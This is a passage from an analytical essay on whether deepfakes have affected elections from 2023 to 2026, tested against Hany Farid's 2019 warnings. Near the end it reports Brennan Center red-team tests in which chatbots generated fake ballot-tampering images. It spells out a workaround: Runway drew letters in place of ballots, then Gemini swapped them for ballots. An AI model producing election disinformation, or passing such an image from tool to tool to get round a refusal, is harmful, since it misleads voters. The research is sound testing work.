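Šimečka lost to Robert Fico, who had promised to end military aid to Ukraine. Farid brought up the case in August 2024 in a written debate with Chris McIsaac of the R Street Institute, a think tank. In Farid and McIsaac (2024), in *Will AI-Generated Misinformation Impact the Results of the 2024 Presidential Election*, he wrote that Šimečka had led by four points 48 hours before the vote and lost by five. He added that nobody could say how much of this nine-point swing was due to the fake, and called the case a cautionary tale. (He also called it a presidential election.)

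There are good reasons to think the fake caused only a small part of the apparent swing. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, point out that Fico's supporters tended to distrust pollsters and avoid answering them, so the polls probably understated his support. The exit polls are stronger evidence, because they also put Šimečka ahead even though they were taken after any last-minute change of mind. Much of the apparent swing was therefore probably polling error.

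Fico's party finished roughly 148,000 votes ahead, so about 74,000 people would have had to switch from Šimečka to Fico to produce that margin. Even if each of the clip's counted views came from a different person, that would be about three-quarters of its viewers. De Nadal and Jančárik also describe an electorate already receptive to Fico. Only 18 per cent of Slovaks trusted their government, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation.

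Afifi, however, argues in *The Mobilising Effect of AI-Generated Misinformation* that the recording brought out disenchanted voters who would otherwise have stayed at home, but describes the analysis as speculative. De Nadal and Jančárik themselves warn against dismissing the clip. It also spread through chain emails and closed Telegram channels, where nobody could count the audience, and Slovak law limits what the media can report during a period of silence before a vote. The evidence does not support a confident claim that the fake decided the election, but it does not show that the fake had no effect.

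The Slovak clip and the robocall had no moving face. Farid had warned in 2019 of a lip-sync deepfake with a synthetic voice, but the forgers found they needed only the voice. Farid's soft biometric model tracked the face and head, so it could not have detected either fake.

### The Harris crowd and the liar's dividend

On 7 August 2024 Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate for president, arrived at a Detroit aircraft hangar for a rally that her campaign said drew 15,000 people. Four days later Donald Trump posted that nobody had been at the plane and that Harris had "A.I.'d" the crowd in a photograph. Reporters from several news organisations had filmed the crowd from many angles.

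Farid ran the photograph through two programs trained to find traces of generative AI, and neither found any. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump, railing about crowd sizes, falsely claims a photo from a Harris* (2024), GetReal Labs, a company he co-founded, had developed both programs. He also compared several versions of the picture and found only simple changes to brightness or contrast, and perhaps some sharpening. In an email quoted by Poynter (2024), he attributed the halo around people's heads to the lighting in the hangar. He attributed the distorted hands that some users had noticed to a low-resolution copy.

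Farid said in MPR News' *Why false claims that a picture of a Kamala Harris rally was* (2024) that "the mere existence of deepfakes and generative AI allows people to deny reality." Analysis of the picture was hardly needed, since there were so many others, and it did not settle the matter for Trump. When a reporter asked him about the claim that week, Trump replied that he couldn't say who was there.

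This comes much closer to Farid's 2019 prediction than the 2020 claim about George Floyd's arrest, because a presidential candidate was using the existence of AI to reject inconvenient evidence. But Farid had most in mind politicians denying their own misconduct, and Trump was denying a rival's success. Mark Robinson, who lost heavily as the Republican candidate for governor of North Carolina, is a closer match. When CNN linked him to offensive posts on a pornography site, he suggested that AI was behind them. Poynter's end-of-year review listed his case among the year's attempts to dismiss material as AI-made.

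In *The Liar's Dividend* (2024), Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested whether such denials work, using five survey experiments on more than 15,000 American adults. They showed people reports of real scandals involving politicians, each followed by a made-up response from the politician. Some responses falsely called the story misinformation, and either suggested that nobody could know what was true or urged supporters to rally against the other side. Both versions raised support for the politician, including among people of the opposing party, and raised it more than silence or an apology did.

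However, the denials worked against scandals reported in text and were largely ineffective against video. That is reassuring, since Farid was worried about genuine recordings, but it may not last, because the result depends on people trusting video more than text, and they have less reason to as synthetic video improves.

### How many deepfakes there were

Several groups tried to measure how much of the year's political falsehood involved AI. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan classified every case on WIRED's list for the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*. Vice reported counts by the News Literacy Project, an American education group, and the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, published its own figure in December 2024. The largest set of confirmed American examples is in *A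 Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement Around the 2024 US*, by Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues.

| Who counted | What they examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kapoor and Narayanan | 78 known uses of AI in elections worldwide in 2024 | 39 meant to deceive |
| News Literacy Project | About 1,000 examples of misinformation about the US election | About 6 per cent used AI |
| Meta | Misinformation rated by fact-checkers on its platforms around major 2024 elections | Under 1 per cent was AI content about politics or social topics |
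| Alan Turing Institute | AI-made items that went viral in the 2024 European elections | 27 |
| Postiglione and colleagues | Confirmed deepfakes on social media around the US election, May to December 2024 | 231 |

WIRED's list, in the first row, is far from complete. Postiglione and colleagues, in the last row, found almost three times as many deepfakes around one country's election as WIRED had listed for the whole world. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the list may be missing many entries, and they found that one video on it used a hired actor and no AI. Meta's figure depends on what fact-checkers chose to examine and could recognise as AI. The AFP fact-checker who debunked the Slovak recording said he knew of no affordable, reliable way to detect AI-made audio. Meta's count also leaves out telephones and Telegram, where the robocall and the Slovak clip began. The Turing Institute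 counted only what went viral, so it would have missed a fake that reached a few thousand people in a marginal district.

These gaps affect the totals more than the proportions. Cheapfakes were seven times as common as AI-made items in the News Literacy Project's collection, and Kapoor and Narayanan cite an Indian fact-checker who reviewed about ten times as many cheapfakes and conventional edits as deepfakes. The simple methods that dominated in 2020 still dominated in 2024. PolitiFact quoted the security expert Bruce Schneier as saying that AI drove neither of the two big falsehoods of the final weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about federal hurricane relief.

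Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated that each of the 39 deceptive items would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI. The $150 Kramer paid supports their estimates, since a human impersonator might have charged about the same. But far fewer people can imitate a candidate for a state legislature than can imitate Biden, so the estimates probably understate what AI adds in small races.

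None of these counts measures persuasion. The Turing Institute found almost no evidence that AI had affected the European results, and thought the viral items mostly reached people who already agreed with them. It also concluded, according to Gizmodo, that a realistic deepfake can reinforce people's beliefs even when they know it is fake.

### What Farid said about 2024

Farid kept a public web page of deepfakes from the presidential campaign. Truepic, which he advises, published a version called *Deepfakes & Elections* (2024) and invited readers to send in further examples or corrections. That version is dated 28 March 2024, more than seven months before the vote, so it cannot show how many deepfakes appeared over the whole campaign. VentureBeat's article on the project said that deepfakes "will be pervasive" in the election. As in 2019, this prediction came from the reporter, not Farid.

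But Farid also made a bolder claim in the August debate than any he had made to Congress in 2019. He wrote that misinformation made with AI "will definitely impact the 2024 election", though he added that nobody knew by how much. The claim is almost impossible to refute, because any effect at all would satisfy it. McIsaac also expected an impact, but correctly predicted that it would be smaller than people feared. After the vote, the R Street Institute's *AI and the 2024 Election Part III* cited many experts who agreed that the harm had been far less extreme than feared.

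McIsaac had argued that AI had not seriously disrupted the primaries. Farid replied that the damage had come as "a million cuts" to public trust rather than as one major event. He cited the belief that Trump won in 2020, the rumour that Bill Gates wanted to implant microchips through vaccines, and denial of climate change. He said, though, that all of this happened "without the full power of generative AI and deepfakes". The examples show that misinformation does harm, which McIsaac had not disputed, but they provide little evidence about what deepfakes add.

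In December, Michigan Public (2024) carried an NPR report that the expected wave of deceptive deepfakes had not really materialised. In it, Farid described the "nightmare situation" as a bombshell image, video or recording appearing around election day that "would just set the world on fire". He does not seem to have said publicly whether he now thinks his 2019 warnings were early, wrong or borne out.

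Farid's claims about what would appear were arguably borne out in 2024, the last of the three years he had named. A robocall with a convincing fake of a presidential candidate's voice reached thousands of voters, and another candidate dismissed the genuine Harris photograph as AI. This reading is somewhat generous, because Representative Sherrill had asked about video. Farid had said only that disruption could happen, and none has been demonstrated in the American elections of 2020, 2022 and 2024.

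Farid's warnings can be defended as early because the tools had only just become good enough. He told the student interviewers that people tend to overestimate what technology will do in one year and underestimate what it will do in ten. He was talking about his research, but the remark also fits his election warnings. However, any forecast without a final date, including Farid's, can be defended as early.

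Kapoor and Narayanan make the best argument that Farid was wrong. They argue that people seek out falsehoods that fit what they already believe, and that spreading a falsehood is harder than making one. If so, better forgeries will not bring the disruption Farid described, because quality was never the obstacle. The Biden recording gives their view some support, since it was good enough and cheap enough but had no measurable effect. However, it reached fewer than 10,000 phones, and newsrooms had exposed it before the polls opened. A convincing fake that reached millions in the last hours of a close race would test their view much more severely, but there had been none in an American election by the end of 2024.

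## Elections in 2025 and the 2026 midterms

By 2026, campaigns could fake convincing video of an opponent as well as the voice, and some did so under their own names. In 2019 Farid had talked about hostile states and hacked accounts, but he had not described a national party committee making a deepfake and putting its name on it.

### A false withdrawal in Ireland

The fake that came closest to the earlier fears spread on Facebook in the last days before Ireland's presidential election of 24 October 2025. The video looked like a bulletin from RTÉ, the national broadcaster, and seemed to show Catherine Connolly, the independent who led the polls, announcing that she was leaving the race. Another candidate, Jim Gavin, had withdrawn earlier that month, so the claim was not obviously false. Connolly condemned the video as an attempt to mislead voters, and Meta took it down.

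She won about 63 per cent of first-preference votes, more than 30 points ahead of Heather Humphreys. The fake did not cost her the election, but a few thousand supporters could have believed it and stayed at home without noticeably changing a lead that large.

Like the New Hampshire robocall, a fake announcement that a candidate has withdrawn can affect turnout without changing anyone's opinion of the candidate, and voters only have to believe it until the polls close. Most experiments on political deepfakes have measured how people felt about a politician after seeing an invented scandal, so they are a poor guide to what a fake withdrawal could do in a close race.

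### The Talarico adverts

The best-known American case is a series of adverts about James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the US Senate in Texas. The National Republican Senatorial Committee (NRSC), the Republican Party's campaign arm for Senate races, released the first in March 2026. It showed an AI-generated Talarico reading out his old posts from X. PolitiFact found that the posts were real, but Talarico had never filmed himself reading them.

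The NRSC also added new remarks. According to KION, a California television station, the fake Talarico admired the posts as he went, with comments such as "oh, this one is so touching", and there is no evidence that the real Talarico ever made them. A narrator called the advert a "dramatic reading". The words "AI GENERATED" stayed on screen for almost the whole advert, but they were small, mostly faint and in a bottom corner.

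Farid looked at the video after its release. RoboRhythms, a technology site, reports that he called it "hyper-realistic" apart from a slight mismatch between sound and picture, and said, "I don't think that most people would immediately know it is fake." Seven years earlier, in 2019, Representative Sherrill had asked about this kind of video, a convincing deepfake of a candidate for Congress.

In June a group called Citizens for Sanity posted more AI adverts about Talarico on X. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general and Talarico's Republican opponent, released his own around the start of September. Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, describes an AI-generated Talarico who writes in a Bible with a crayon and delivers a "fabricated monologue" on God and gender. Walker (2026), in *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you*, however,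 reports that the speech combined things Talarico had said, some of them reworded and some taken out of context. Walker's account is more specific and probably more accurate, so the advert seems to have invented the performance and some of the wording but based the opinions on Talarico's record.

Walker does not mention a label on Paxton's advert, and Paxton had little reason under Texas law to add one. The state's 2019 ban on deceptive election videos applies only in the last 30 days before a vote, and his advert came out about two months before. A bill to require disclosure of AI in political adverts passed the Texas House in 2025 but stalled in the Senate, according to The Texas Tribune (2026).

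Talarico answered that he had tried to ban deepfakes through legislation "because they are misleading", and that his opponents were "lying about a candidate in this race". Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Walker that Paxton would probably have done better to present the quotes on their own. By having a synthetic Talarico deliver them, Paxton invited an argument about AI rather than about Talarico's views. *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads* (Greenwood, 2026) describes a poll in which 95 per cent of likely voters called it unacceptable for a campaign to make an AI video of an opponent saying something the opponent never said.

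Talarico won the seat. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, counts him among the most deepfaked candidates of the year. His victory shows that a candidate can win despite a run of good deepfakes, but it reveals little about how many votes he lost to them. Republicans lost heavily at every level that November, and the deepfake adverts were a small part of a heavily advertised campaign. Wesleyan Media Project's *2026 Elections* (2026) puts advertising in the Texas race at more than $112 million between 8 and 27 September. Paxton spent almost nothing on adverts in those weeks, so his deepfake probably spread mainly through X and the news coverage it provoked.

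### What the $187 million paid for

After the vote, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) cited a total from Poynter's Loreben Tuquero that was more than 3,000 times the 2024 figure.

The total almost certainly comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising. It had been publishing a running count all year, and its 2024 figure of less than $50,000 fits the comparison. Deck adds that 90 per cent of the adverts came from groups affiliated with the Republicans. In Wesleyan's October count, Republicans accounted for 81 per cent of the adverts and 88 per cent of the spending, so the 90 per cent is more likely a share of spending.

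| Wesleyan release, 2026 | Adverts found | Estimated spending | From Republican or conservative sponsors | Carrying an AI label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | 33 | About $20 million | 70% of adverts | 48% |
| September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 80% of adverts | 31% |
| October | 220 | $137 million | 81% of adverts | 27% |

These sums cover more than deepfakes. Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) explains that the list includes any advert "generated or enhanced" with AI. Researchers found the adverts by following news reports, searching for disclaimers and watching for AI visuals, then used an outside firm's estimate of what each had cost to run. Rogelberg notes that the AI may have supplied anything from a stock shot of a handshake to a candidate's likeness. The sums include the full cost of an advert's airtime even if a handshake is its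 only AI content.

The list omits adverts whose use of AI nobody noticed, so the total understates the use of AI in political advertising. The total also includes adverts that are not deepfakes, and the September release gives no separate figure for deepfakes.

The fall in labelling is also less certain than it looks in the table. Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, the May release, is based on only 33 adverts. Because a disclaimer is one of the things that gets an advert onto the list, the true share with labels was probably lower throughout. No federal rule required a disclaimer. By June, more than 30 states had passed some law on AI in political adverts, most often requiring labels on deepfakes, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), a guide from the law firm Wiley.

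Some of the material these laws cover is almost cartoonish. Walker considers the adverts for Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, closer to memes than to deepfakes. In New York, Democrats asked election officials to investigate an AI advert by the Republican candidate for governor, saying it lacked a required label. The candidate replied that the advert was satire.

### The Brennan Center's chatbot tests

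All this advertising came from sponsors who identified themselves. Someone who wanted to stay anonymous could use the same kind of tools. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, tested how far consumer products would help such a person. Ahmed (2026), one of the researchers, describes the tests in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*.

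The team first sent six chatbots false claims about rigged machines, mass fraud and voting by noncitizens, drawn from the profiles and feeds of people who deny election results. None endorsed the claims, even under pressure, though some got details wrong. Claude, for instance, correctly rejected the idea that bribing a single election worker could rig a vote, but wrongly said that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

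In the second test, the team asked for deceptive images, video and audio, and every tool it tried produced something convincing. The results included a person stuffing a stack of postal ballots into a drop box, a memo on federal letterhead claiming that millions of voters were ineligible, and an invented raid on people registering voters. Most of these do not impersonate anyone, so they are closer to illustrated versions of the false stories about voting that dominated 2020.

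The team then gave the fakes back to the chatbots and asked whether the images were authentic. Most chatbots got this wrong, even with images they had generated themselves. California's AI Transparency Act then took effect, requiring companies to attach data on an image's origin and offer the public free detection tools. The chatbots failed again when the team retested them.

By October, some safeguards had become stronger and others weaker. ChatGPT, which had occasionally produced realistic fakes in the first round, now produced cartoons in response to the prompts about election fraud. Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images. Meta AI produced a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April, although some of the text was garbled. Partial refusals were easy to get around. When the team asked Runway for a picture of someone tampering with postal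 ballots, it drew the scene with ordinary letters instead. The team then uploaded the picture to Gemini, which replaced the letters with ballots on request.

Ahmed's account shows that in the month before the midterms, anyone with a chatbot could make a plausible fake picture about voting. It does not measure how often the tools complied, or whether anybody used such pictures on real voters. The account is directly relevant to Farid's claim that detection lags behind forgery, because a voter who asked a chatbot about a suspicious picture would often have been wrongly reassured.

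### Covert fakes and genuine recordings

In October OpenAI reported that it had stopped the clearest covert operation of the season, in which Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to create seven imaginary journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets around the world. The 2020 dossier on Hunter Biden, which had a non-existent author, used the same method on a smaller scale. Ahmed does not indicate that the Iranian stories were aimed at particular American contests.

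Nate Persily, who co-directs Stanford's law and AI initiative, told Walker that he worries less about fakes deceiving people than about bad actors dismissing something real as another deepfake. Farid gave Congress nearly the same warning in 2019. Persily offered no example from the campaign, and no 2026 case stands out as clearly as Trump's denial of the Harris crowd did in 2024.

The Talarico adverts combined real posts and remarks with a fake performance. A politician targeted this way can truthfully say that the video is fake, and viewers who hear this may conclude that the politician never held the opinions in it.

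### Whether a deepfake changed any result

As of early December 2026, nobody had shown that a deepfake changed the result of any midterm contest. The headline of Javaid's article, published three weeks after the vote, makes the stronger claim that AI adverts did not sway voters. Republican strategists in the article concluded only that campaigns were still learning how to use AI and had a lot left to try.

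A candidate's loss is weak evidence that the adverts failed. Republicans bought about four-fifths of them and did badly nearly everywhere, so the adverts would look useless even if each had helped a little.

Before the vote, opinions differed on whether AI adverts worked. KION quoted a source familiar with the NRSC's thinking who called AI "consistently effective", and strategists and experts in The Express Tribune (2026) also thought the adverts seemed to work. People who commission adverts have an interest in saying they work. FiftyPlusOne, a polling site, collected reasons to think that such adverts backfire, including general distrust of AI. Andrew Cuomo lost the 2025 race for mayor of New York to Zohran Mamdani after running AI adverts against him.

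*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports on a meeting of researchers at Georgetown University. The researchers met a few days before the election, so they had no results to work from. Bode and Groome write that fundamental questions remain about AI's reliability and effectiveness.

To show that a deepfake decided a contest, an investigator would need to know how many people saw it before voting and how many changed their votes because of it. Suppose N voters saw the fake, and it caused a net share s of them to switch from the candidate it targeted to the other candidate. Each switch changes the margin by two votes, so the fake was decisive only if 2Ns is larger than the winner's margin. If a million people voted, half of them saw the fake, and the targeted candidate lost by 10,000 votes, s would have to be above 1 per cent.

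Platforms and broadcasters hold data that could give a rough value for N. Estimating s is much harder, because an experiment that compares two groups needs about 39,000 people in each to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a one-point shift in an evenly split vote. Barari and colleagues had fewer than 6,000 participants in all. Their finding that deepfakes do no more harm than ordinary attacks is good evidence against large effects, but it cannot exclude an effect big enough to settle a very close race.

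An experiment should also compare people who saw the NRSC advert with people who saw a narrator read out the same posts. Otherwise, researchers would attribute to the deepfake damage that the posts did by themselves. If a fake were covert, investigators might not even learn who had seen it.

Deepfakes could cause other harms even if they have little effect on votes. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, told Walker that a video of a public figure doing something bad may leave viewers with negative feelings even if they know it is synthetic. Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, worries that candidates will spend their time correcting falsehoods instead of presenting their platform, and that voters will decide to believe nothing.

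### Farid's view in 2026

Farid sounded much gloomier in 2026 than he had before Congress. PYMNTS's *Deepfakes Leave Digital Forensics Expert Doubting His Abilities* (2026) summarises a New York Times profile of him published on 14 June. His research had found that most people could no longer tell real photographs, videos and voice recordings from AI-made ones, and he had begun to fail his own tests. "I feel like I'm going blind," he said.

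The headline is overstated, much as headlines were in 2019. In the same account, Farid told a class at Berkeley that he was still confident in his abilities. He could no longer tell whether something was fake by looking and listening. Forensic analysis still worked, but it took time. He told the students that the average social media post has a half-life of under 90 seconds and that "Within 20 minutes, the whole ballgame's basically over."

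That puts a number on his 2019 argument about speed, which fits some election fakes better than others. Fact-checkers took about seven hours to debunk the Slovak recording after it reached Facebook, which is far too slow by Farid's measure. The Talarico adverts, however, came from known sponsors and appeared weeks or months before the vote, so reporters had plenty of time to explain what was wrong with them.

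In October, CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* reported Farid's estimate that half of the content widely viewed on the internet is fake. Like his earlier ratio of forgers to detectors, the estimate is a striking round number that is hard to check. It covers all kinds of online content, and "fake" can include far more than deepfakes, so it does not imply that half of what voters saw about candidates was forged.

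Farid's most specific remark on the midterms was about how real the video in the NRSC advert looked. He does not seem to have estimated the odds of a deepfake deciding a race, and he had not done so in 2019 either. The researchers who expect small effects could accept nearly everything he said in 2026, since even a fake that nobody can spot may persuade hardly anyone who was not already persuaded.

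He also had a commercial interest in the subject through his detection company, GetReal. In *A deepfake can ruin you before breakfast*, a Scientific American interview about fraud, sexual imagery and disinformation, he explained that the company had begun with single files and then expanded to live video calls, where impostors had started to appear. He expects reliable detection to arrive for calls first, because a forger on a call has to produce the fake in real time, while the detector can wait five seconds and collect hundreds of frames. Someone forging a file or a recording, the form nearly every election fake has taken so far, can work all day until the fake is good before releasing it.
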